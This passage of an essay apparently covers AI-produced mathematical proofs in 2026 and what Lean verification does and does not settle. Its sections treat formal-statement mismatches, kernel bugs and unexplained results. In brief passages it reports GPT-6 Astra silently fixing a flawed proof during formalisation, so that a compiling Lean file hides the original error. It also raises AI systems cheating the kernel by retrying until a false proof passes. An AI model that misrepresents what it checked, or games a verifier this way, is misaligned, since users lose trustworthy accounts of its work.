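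Proofs in this area usually encode each colour as a long string of bits and test the string by changing some bits at random. A reader has to know how often a correctly encoded string passes the test (its completeness) and how often a badly wrong one does (its soundness). To follow the argument, Moshkovitz asked Astra for reasonable versions of these two claims, and Astra had to combine statements from all over the paper to produce them.

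By the end of the night she could identify the main novelty, a strange recursive code that resembles neither the "long code" nor the "short code" familiar to specialists. She had not yet worked out why it succeeded, and she still thought a proof using a more natural code might exist. She had also noticed that the release contains direct proofs of the conjecture's main consequences, including the one for Max Cut, which do not use the conjecture. Her messages were first impressions, and she may have changed her mind after further study.

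Knowing only that the conjecture is true is still useful. Many of Moshkovitz's colleagues had doubted it, and they now have a strong reason to stop looking for a fast algorithm that would refute it. But hopes of finding a better proof and using the new code elsewhere depend on somebody understanding the paper. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the 372 results had yet been understood.

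### The dispute over the release

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a group of more than 800 mathematicians that includes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, condemned the release on 7 October. AHM (2026) wrote that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics. It called posting more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

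Both sides appealed to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. A week before the release, AGMAI had published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), based partly on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. *Responsible Release* first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use. It then asks companies that produce significant results anyway to release them as soon as possible. OpenAI followed only the second request, which supports both AHM's claim that the company ignored part of the advice and OpenAI's claim that it drew on the rest.

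OpenAI said it wanted to enable further progress in mathematics. It defended testing unreleased models as a way to develop better tools for scientists, and said it was working on a responsible release of the model behind the results. As AGMAI had asked, it published the number of problems attempted and estimates of the computing cost. But AGMAI also wanted the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for every result, and OpenAI supplied them for only ten. AGMAI wanted a repository that no AI company controlled. OpenAI used its own GitHub page and said it was looking at alternatives. AGMAI also holds that companies should pay for the work of understanding their results, and that existing nonprofit institutions should decide how to spend the money. OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs, but gave no details.

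In an update to *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson replied to AHM that nobody would expect the mathematician G. H. Hardy to have asked Srinivasa Ramanujan who wanted all his strange new identities. He agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, and thought people who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. The comparison works against the complaint that nobody asked for the results, but less well against the complaint about volume, since Ramanujan wrote Hardy letters and then worked with him for years, while OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in a day. An algebraic topologist told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians now had to either check it all or concede that the conjectures were proved.

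*What even is mathematical output?* (Roberts, 2026) describes some mathematicians who were searching the papers for ideas or trying to improve the results, and others who preferred to ignore them because they did not want to help the company for free. The physicist Rikab Gambhir mocked the release on Tao's blog. *Why are we even doing all this?* (Gambhir, 2026) compares it to Borges's imaginary library of every possible book, which contains countless truths that nobody can find or understand. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems site, announced changes to draw more attention to why results are true and make the site less of a scoreboard.

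### Two proofs in November

On 20 November Alpöge posted four pages on his personal website announcing that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's models. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is an archive of 17.4 million lines of Lean. The proof covers the generalized hypothesis, which also describes primes in regular sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... By Alpöge's estimate, a version that people could read would run to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day.

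Few mathematicians had doubted the Riemann hypothesis. Computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros, and mathematicians had spent a century proving theorems that assumed it. Those theorems now hold unconditionally, although nobody can say why the hypothesis is true. Pagel expects the archive to contain new connections between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where to look for them.

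The next result, three days later, was VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is a sum of products. Each product multiplies one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and the sum includes every possible choice. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant, familiar from linear algebra, uses the same products but subtracts half of them, giving *ad* − *bc*. Computers can calculate determinants quickly because many terms can be combined or cancelled. Valiant conjectured that permanents have no such shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an *n* by *n* grid grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

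Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later that day. Both companies provided Lean versions. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that calculating the permanent takes at least about exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant *c*, while OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power *n*^*k*, which equals exp(*k* log *n*). Anthropic's bound is stronger, but both are far below the roughly 2^*n* operations that the best known method takes. The proofs do not apply to number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, because adding and subtracting are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant.

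### What people had understood by December

By early December, the year's results were in very different states.

| State | Results | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and understood | Unit distance | Experts read the disproof, improved it and applied it elsewhere |
| Checked and partly understood | The August results, Navier–Stokes, the first step towards Riemann | Specialists could explain some of the results or had worked on related approaches |
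| Checked but not understood | Unique Games, Riemann, VP ≠ VNP | Lean accepted the proofs, but nobody had shown a full grasp of them |
| Probably understood by its author, but not established | A candidate quantum theory of gravity | A Stanford physicist developed it over months of work with GPT-6 Astra |
| Neither checked nor understood | The black hole papers and others without Lean proofs | Experts could not tell whether the arguments worked |

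The placement of VP ≠ VNP is provisional because its proofs were less than two weeks old. In July, Alpöge used AI to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. That result belongs in the first row because the counterexample is easy to check and mathematicians have since worked out how to explain it.

Mathematicians also began to improve the October results. One concerned how fast a computer can multiply two *n*-digit numbers. Since the 1960s nobody had beaten a running time proportional to *n* log *n*. OpenAI's method takes about *n*(log *n*)^0.9999999999999, which for trillion-digit numbers would save less than a trillionth of the work. Within a week, Roberts reported that the bound was "dropping rapidly", mostly through posts on X. These improvements are evidence that people could work with the argument, but weak evidence that they understood it, since somebody can improve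 a bound by adjusting a few steps of the argument or asking an AI system to do it.

AI systems improved some October results faster than people did. In October OpenAI showed that multiplying two *n* by *n* grids of numbers takes at most about *n*^(9/4) steps, compared with *n*³ for the school method. On 24 November it announced a proof that the exponent 9/4 cannot be lowered. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis came 45 days after the 199-page partial result. The partial result has by far the shorter proof, so mathematicians who want to understand why the zeros lie where they do may still have to start with it, even though the full theorem is stronger.

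## What machine checking settles and what it leaves open

Mathematicians accept the Unique Games and Riemann proofs because Lean verified them, although nobody has yet followed either argument in full. Whether Lean's verification is reason enough depends on what it covers and what people still have to check themselves.

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom, which needs no proof, or a consequence of two earlier statements, as *B* follows from *A* and "*A* implies *B*". Mathematicians adopted this definition, but Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of nobody who has tried to submit a paper written this way. A published proof is closer to a summary that convinces experts they could write out the full list. Proof assistants make the full list practical because a computer fills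 in most of the small steps and then checks them all.

### How Lean reaches a verdict

A person or an AI system first writes the formal statement, which is the exact version of the claim in Lean's language. For the earlier theorem about odd numbers, it would read roughly "for every natural number *n*, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*²." Each term in the statement refers to a definition. Many definitions come from a shared library called Mathlib. It contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

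In Lean, a statement is a type, the programming term for a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof that *A* implies *B* is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. Checking a proof is therefore much like checking that a program never adds a number to a word.

The author then supplies a proof, usually as short commands such as "use induction". Lean expands the commands into a proof term, which leaves out no steps. For the odd numbers, the term has two main parts. One proves the claim for *n* = 0. The other is a function that turns a proof for any *n* into a proof for *n* + 1, using *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)².

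Lean's kernel, the small core of the program, checks each step of the proof term against fixed rules. The parts of Lean that build the term do not have to be reliable, because the kernel should reject any invalid term, whether it comes from a bug in a command or an AI system trying to cheat.

Lean can also list the axioms behind a theorem. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three, so an unexpected fourth is a warning sign. So is "sorry", which people write in place of a step they have not proved. Logicians have shown that Lean's rules are free of contradictions exactly when standard set theory, with the added assumption that certain extremely large infinite sets exist, is also free of them. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) found the stronger result that the two systems can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

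Finally, an independent program can check the proof term again, so a false proof has to pass both checks. The main such program is nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

Machine checking can require a powerful computer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. According to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Anthropic asked him to look at the proof, but his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen the code compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

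### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture shows how easily the two can come apart. It says that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes, as in 20 = 7 + 13. Suppose somebody writes this formal version:

For every even number *n* from 6 up, there are primes *p* and *q* such that (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0.

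In school arithmetic this is Goldbach's conjecture for numbers from 6 up. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and subtraction between them stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. We can therefore choose *p* = 3 and *q* = 3 every time, because their sum is 6 and 6 − *n* is 0 for every *n* from 6 up. Each step of this proof is valid, but it has nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture. Writing *p* + *q* = *n* instead would fix the statement, and the easy proof would fail.

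In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) built a deliberately misleading statement with this flaw. All six kernels that checked the proof accepted it. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 gave the right total only for the number 6.

Other errors in a statement become apparent when someone tries to prove it. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. In Buzzard's example, an author writes "natural numbers", forgetting that these include 0 in Lean. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the kernel should reject any attempted proof. Proof assistants are therefore good at exposing mistakes that make a statement false, but they don't detect mistakes that make it easier to prove than intended or change what it is about.

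### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians first argued at length about relying on a computer after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colours. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long list. They then used a computer to show that none of the arrangements could occur in this smallest map, so no map needs five colours. The list had 1,482 arrangements, and the computer took more than a thousand hours, according to Asterisk's *Automating Math*.

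In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT" (the four colour theorem) and that probably none ever would. According to Tanswell and Berg's *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, he argued that the proof has a large gap, which Appel and Haken filled by running an experiment on a machine. He concluded that people know the theorem partly from evidence, as they know results in physics, and not from reasoning alone. Either the program or the hardware could have had a bug; a mathematician later found a fault in Intel's Pentium chip after it caused errors in his calculations with primes. Tymoczko also held that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a person can grasp and verify it as a whole.

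Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that traditional proofs rely on evidence too, since readers have to believe that somebody did the calculations correctly. Computers are also better than people at routine calculation. Requiring proofs to be surveyable would also rule out results that mathematicians accept and that were proved without a computer. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, runs to thousands of pages by many authors. No individual can survey it, and the people who worked on it believe it contains many errors, though only ones experts could easily fix.

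Mathematicians want more from a proof than reliability. A standard test for whether a large number is prime uses random choices, and a non-prime passes each repetition at most a quarter of the time. The chance that it passes 50 repetitions is below one in 10³⁰, far lower than the chance of a mistake in a long paper, but mathematicians still do not call the test a proof.

Tanswell and Berg quote Buzzard's advice to people who worry about computer proofs: "choose your level of paranoia". A doubter can rerun the program on another machine or, if that is not enough, formalise the whole argument. Georges Gonthier finished formalising the proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq in 2005. His formal proof included the computer's part of the argument, so readers no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's programs, only Coq and the machine that ran it.

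Gonthier's work addressed Tymoczko's worry about error but did not meet his demand that a proof be surveyable. Mathematicians understand the proof's strategy well, but nobody can take in all the cases together, and the list of arrangements gives no simple reason why the answer is four.

### Proof as a social process

Also in 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They opposed the movement to prove computer programs correct by formal methods, but their main claim was about mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem, they said, because colleagues read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use its ideas in their own work. In their view, a proof is a message between people, and a formal verification that nobody wants to read cannot go through this process.

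DeMillo and Lipton returned to the argument in November 2026, when they attacked OpenAI's October release. They argue that nobody knows whether the formal statements are the right ones, that nobody can check the checker without relying on more software, and that a proof nobody reads is useless.

They give a historical example of a wrong statement. In 1750 Leonhard Euler claimed that a solid with flat faces always satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians needed another hundred years to define the solids for which the formula holds. But the example also supports the other side, because a proof assistant would have required a definition at the start, and if that definition had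 included picture frames, no proof should have passed the kernel.

Evidence from 2026 gives the charge some support. By mid-November, 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, but Buzzard found that in about 38 of these cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Buzzard thinks it simply published before finishing some of the formal proofs. Still, readers who see only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could wrongly conclude that its main theorem has been machine-checked.

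*The Footprint Moved*, a much smaller audit by the website Artificial Wasteland, found the same kind of mismatch between the site's own pages and 26 Lean files behind them. It applied Buzzard's four questions to the files: whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts it. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved, and two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean.

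Defenders of formal proof reply that checking a statement is far easier than checking a proof. Buzzard says a Lean expert can usually compare the formal statement with the paper without difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes a couple of lines to state, while Anthropic's proof of it is 13 million lines long.

The reply is weaker in fields whose basic concepts are missing from Mathlib. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, including definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully.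 He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That makes sense, because the theorem says its list is complete. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false.

DeMillo and Lipton also predict that, for truly interesting theorems, people will never finish correcting the definitions and provers will always report failure. But when they wrote this, Lean had already accepted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions.

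Human checking is also weaker than the 1979 argument suggests. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) reports that minor and major mistakes are common in published mathematics, and that authors correct only some of them. Papers in some fields routinely exceed a hundred pages, and referees do not always check them line by line unless the result is especially important. Experienced readers instead rely on the "smell" of an argument, Klowden and Tao's term for a first impression of whether the author knows what they are doing. That impression is less reliable for AI-written proofs, which can look flawless and still contain basic mistakes.

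Some leading mathematicians have used proof assistants because they wanted more than their colleagues' approval. According to Computational Complexity, Thomas Hales wanted to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, was correct. Peter Scholze wanted to be sure of a result of his own. Hales puts the effort of machine-checking the Kepler proof at about 20 years of work, which helps explain why so few people did the same before AI could translate proofs into a form that proof assistants can check.

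### Who checks the checker?

A kernel is software, so it can have bugs. DeMillo and Lipton point out that a reader of a Lean proof relies on the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that inspecting a program's code is not enough to make it safe to trust, because the tools that compile it may be faulty or malicious. DeMillo and Lipton add that every statement follows from a contradiction, so people could use one false theorem in a shared library to prove anything.

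In the summer of 2026, several people found soundness bugs in Lean, mistakes that let the kernel accept false statements. DeMillo and Lipton credit Tao with an account of these bugs, but the post they cite is a guest post by Hales on Tao's blog. Paulson, a computer scientist who has long worked on the proof assistant Isabelle, gives a more detailed account in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), as does de Moura, the creator of Lean, in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

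On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug did not affect the recommended way of checking proofs from untrusted sources.

A more serious case followed three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted it. The kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

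DeMillo and Lipton say that both checkers failed because of "shared architectural blind spots". De Moura says instead that the kernels had two unrelated bugs and the proof happened to exploit both. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, but Kumar had used a week-old version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

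Paulson draws two lessons from the episode. The first is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle's kernel starts from a few simple principles, and its developers built more complicated features from these outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's developers put more of those features inside the kernel. Isabelle, which is Paulson's own system, has also had soundness bugs, but he says it has had far fewer than some others.

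He also doubts the value of independent checkers, because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura supplied some evidence against this. OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all the mistakes the system found. These came from a deliberate search rather than from published false proofs, but they show that a second kernel can protect against errors in the first.

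According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under heavy supervision, together with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. A translation of con-leche into another language guards against bugs in Lean's own compiler. Users can run all the kernels with one command.

Some circularity remains because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that proof assumes that set theory is consistent. The kernels are also not all independent of one another. Parts of one kernel, lean4lean, closely copy the official one, and lean4lean had the same bug in July. Still, a false proof would now have to get past several programs, at least two of which had different faults when the Collatz proof appeared. Neither Paulson nor de Moura reports that any theorem mathematicians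 had relied on turned out to be false because of the bugs.

Two reasons for caution remain. People making honest mistakes are unlikely to stumble on an invalid proof that passes a kernel's checks, but an AI system that keeps trying until Lean accepts something may find one. The largest proofs are also the hardest to recheck. De Moura says the current method for using outside kernels does not scale to the biggest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

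DeMillo and Lipton also cite OpenAI's withdrawn papers as evidence that machine verification is fragile. But none of the three came with Lean code, as Buzzard points out, so they are better evidence for checking more papers by machine.

### What a certificate gives a user

DeMillo and Lipton ask what use an unreadable proof could be, even if the statement is right and the kernel has no bugs. In their view, Lean's verdict gives one bit of information, verified or not, while the value of a proof lies in techniques that other people can use elsewhere.

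Knowing only that a result is true can be very useful, as it was for the complexity theorists who had doubted the Unique Games Conjecture. People can also use a theorem in Mathlib as a step in new proofs without ever having read its proof. Formal proofs are also somewhat easier to update than written ones. In an interview quoted in de Moura's slides, Tao describes a formal proof of a theorem that contained the number 12. When a new paper improved the number to 11, his team changed it in the main statement and ran Lean again. About 90% of the code still worked, and the errors showed them where to fix the rest.

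But Tao's team already understood the proof they were repairing. People trying to understand an unfamiliar AI proof would normally start with the written paper, and Lean may not have checked the argument in it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a simple example. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of this, which factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. At *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 but these factors give −1, so the proof is wrong. Astra silently used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a Lean proof that compiled. A user who saw only that the Lean proof compiled could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

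Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one step, the bound claimed in the paper uses four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. At another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the fluid breaks down still has to check the paper's argument in the ordinary way. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating every mathematical text faithfully is harder than deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. This result concerns the general problem, so it does not mean that AI will fail on a typical paper.

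As a test, DeMillo and Lipton propose that an AI company choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send somebody who can explain it and answer questions from the floor. A speaker who did this well would show that they understood the result, whereas a Lean file alone would not help them answer a question about why the proof works.

Someone who has only a certificate for the theorem about odd numbers can conclude that the first thousand of them add up to 1,000,000, but cannot explain why the total is a square. If they need the sum to start at 3, they can change the statement and rerun the proof, and Lean will report where it fails. But a failed proof does not show that the new statement is false, and Lean will not suggest a repair.

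## How relying on an unexplained result goes wrong

An unexplained result can work for years before it causes trouble. Zittrain describes three dangers: people may use the result in unusual conditions where it no longer holds, several unexplained systems may interact in ways nobody foresaw, and researchers may stop looking for theories because they already have answers. Once people build on such results, an error in one can also invalidate others, and people may be unable to find the cause of a failure.

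### Using a result where it no longer holds

People who know why a result holds can usually tell when it will fail, as the border of dots showed for sums of odd numbers. Without that explanation, they have to guess from past successes how far the result extends. Zittrain compares people in this position to a chicken that expects the farmer to feed it every day and is right until the day he kills it.

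Zittrain's main example is a Google system that recognised objects in photos. Students at MIT altered a photo of a cat in ways people couldn't see, and the system labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the system classified it as a rifle from every angle. The system's builders knew how they had made it but not how it recognised a cat, so they couldn't predict which pictures it would misclassify. The experiments date from before 2019, so they show how relying on an unexplained result can go wrong, not how well today's systems perform.

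Data leakage, a more ordinary version of the same problem, happens when information that would not be available in real use gets into a model's training or test data. Suppose a model predicts who has high blood pressure from data that include which patients take blood pressure drugs. Doctors prescribe those drugs after they diagnose the condition, so the model can score very well and still be useless for finding undiagnosed patients. The test score does not reveal the problem, because the test patients' records contain the same clue, but someone who asks why the model works so well will quickly find the leak.

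Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected such cases in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023). They found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields, and by 2024 their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so we can't infer from it what share of papers have the problem. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage in studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars, the complex models did no better than decades-old statistical methods.

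One proposed safeguard against leakage is a form in which researchers argue that each known type of leakage is absent from their work. Another is to test the model on data collected later, in a different place. This can expose a leak even if nobody understands the model, but it only shows how the model performs under the conditions of the new test.

Theorems are safer in this respect because a theorem's statement lists the conditions under which it holds. If the statement is correct, users who keep to it do not need to understand the proof to know where the theorem applies.

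### When results interact

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest copy of an unremarkable used book about fly genetics cost over $1.7 million on Amazon. He watched the prices for a few days and worked out why. One seller set its price each day at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, so a $50 book would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

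Each seller's pricing rule makes sense on its own. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper. The second, Eisen guessed, did not own the book and would have to buy it from the first if a customer ordered it. Zittrain, who tells the story, notes that it probably involved no machine learning. The rules were so simple that anyone who saw both could have predicted the result by multiplying two numbers. Nobody could make that prediction for two trained systems with unknown rules, but a maximum price would still stop the prices from rising indefinitely.

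The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. A set of *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 unexplained components have 190 pairs and 200 have 19,900. The total number of combinations, counting all sizes, doubles with each added component, reaching about a million for 20 components and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for 200.

How many combinations a tester has to check depends on how people use the components. If a fault never involves more than two of them, checking every pair is enough. If people can combine them freely and a fault may involve several at once, as with drugs, there are too many combinations to test. If all 200 always run together in one finished system, there is only one combination, but the tester still has to try it under many different conditions.

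The number of pairs can also overstate the work of testing them, because one test may cover many pairs. Suppose the components are program options that users can switch on or off. Eight well-chosen tests are enough to try every pair of 20 options in all four on/off settings, and 11 tests are enough for 200 options. Each of the eight tests involves all 190 pairs, though, so if one fails, the tester still has to work out which of them caused the failure. Doctors cannot combine tests in this way by giving a patient ten drugs at once.

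Engineers can reduce the problem by limiting which components can affect one another. If each of 200 components exchanges data with only three others, at most 300 pairs interact directly. But this works only if somebody designs the whole system. Zittrain points out that AI systems will take in data produced by other AI systems, so they can affect one another even though nobody has connected them or is responsible for the combination.

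### Research that stops at answers

Zittrain considers the third danger the most profound. Companies hold much of the data that machine learning needs, and they may be satisfied with predictions that work. If they keep their models private, the academics who most want to explain the results never see the models. Public funding may then also shift towards finding answers without explaining them, and academics may build their careers where the funding is. A researcher on protein folding, the process by which proteins take their shape, told a reporter that this had partly happened in his field. Papers that collected very large data sets tended to get into the most prestigious journals, while papers with new concepts brought far less prestige.

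Losing the explanation would have practical consequences as well as scientific ones. When observations stop fitting a theory, researchers know that something has changed and that they need a better theory. People who have only a list of answers may keep using them after they stop being correct.

This danger has less evidence behind it than the other two. Zittrain was making a forecast, and the claim about what journals reward is one scientist's opinion. Hao and colleagues found that AI has narrowed the range of topics scientists study, not that it has reduced how much theory they produce. Unexplained results can also lead researchers to theories, as aspirin did. To make that easier, Zittrain suggests that companies deposit their hidden data sets and algorithms with academic institutions once the public uses them widely enough. The proposal is modeled on patent law, which protects inventors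 from copying but requires them to publish how their inventions work.

### How an error spreads

A large proof depends on many lemmas, which are smaller results proved on the way to the main one. If a theorem needs 1,000 lemmas and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. For that chance to reach 99%, each lemma's error rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

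The calculation changes if errors share a cause. If the lemmas come in 100 groups of ten, and each group is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance that all are right rises to about 90%. If all 1,000 depend on a single assumption that has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance is 99.9%. The average number of wrong lemmas is still one, but errors occur less often and in larger numbers. Machine checking makes this pattern more common in mathematics because it removes most isolated slips, leaving mainly the risks that many results share, such as a wrong definition in a shared library or a bug in the proof checker's kernel.

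Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a small case in which one sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts in October. Only one manuscript contained the error, but the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI withdrew them within a day, before other researchers could build much on them. A more serious error in quantum complexity theory lasted seven years.

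### The low-degree test

Early in 2020, five computer scientists announced a theorem called MIP\* = RE. It concerns a verifier with an ordinary computer who questions two provers with unlimited computing power. The provers cannot communicate, but they may share entangled quantum particles, which can make their answers match in ways that would otherwise be impossible. MIP\* is the class of problems for which the provers can convince the verifier of every true "yes" answer but almost never of a false one. RE is the class of problems, such as whether a given program will ever stop, for which a computer search would eventually confirm every "yes" but might run forever if the answer is "no". According to the theorem, the two classes are the same. The result also disproved the Connes embedding conjecture, an old problem in pure mathematics.

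The proof relied on the low-degree test, a way of catching provers who cheat. The verifier checks whether all of a prover's answers come from one simple polynomial, such as *x* + 2*y*. It asks one prover for the polynomial's value at a random point, say *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, where the value is 5. It gives the other prover a line through that point, such as *y* = 2, and asks for the polynomial along the line, which is *x* + 4. This also equals 5 at *x* = 1, so the provers pass. The test is sound if provers who nearly always pass must be using one such polynomial.

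*Three-player entangled XOR games are NP-hard to approximate* (Vidick, 2013) offered a proof that the test stays sound when the provers share entanglement. A journal published the paper in 2016. According to *Quantum soundness of the classical low individual degree test* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020), four later results relied on the proof, including MIP\* = RE. After the MIP\* = RE announcement, researchers found that Vidick's proof was wrong.

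The proof dealt with polynomials in one variable, then two, then three and so on, and the possible error grew with each variable. Vidick had added a step called consolidation to bring the error back down, which applied the theorem again to the cases where the approximation was worst. But each new application also needed consolidation, with a larger error than before, and eventually the error was too large for the theorem to apply.

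Ji and colleagues, the same five people, did not know how to repair this step, so they changed the test. Their version limits the exponent of each variable separately. It lets the possible error grow with the number of variables, which makes consolidation unnecessary. The new test is weaker. In its simplest form with 100 variables, provers who use a polynomial whose degree is one too high can still pass at least 99% of the time. But the test was still strong enough to prove MIP\* = RE. By early October 2020 a second version of the proof was online, and Computational Complexity (2020) told the story with a happy ending. The 2022 revision, Ji, Natarajan and colleagues' *MIP\* = RE*, lists the new test among its foundations.

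An *Erratum* (2020) to the original paper, published that December, says the proofs of its main results are invalid and that nobody knows whether its central theorem is true. Ji and colleagues also left open whether several other results that relied on it still held.

The people involved were leading experts, and their understanding of the subject helped them recover from the error, though it had not prevented the error or exposed it quickly. They knew what the larger proof needed from the test, so they could see that a weaker test would be enough, and they had a new proof within months. People who had only believed that the test was sound would have learned that five results no longer had valid proofs, but not which of the five could still be proved.

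Machine checking might have caught the error at the start. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, used AI agents under human supervision to write a Lean proof that the replacement test is sound. The work took 63 days and produced 126,367 lines. They recorded 25 places where the Lean version and the published proof did not at first agree. Some were faults in the Lean version and others were mistakes in the published proof. For example, the published proof requires one quantity to be at least the number of variables times the degree limit, but a later step needs it to be at least 400 times that product. With the conditions corrected, the test is sound with the same error bound as before. According to Lu and colleagues, Vidick has since built on their work to complete a machine-checked proof of the full MIP\* = RE theorem.

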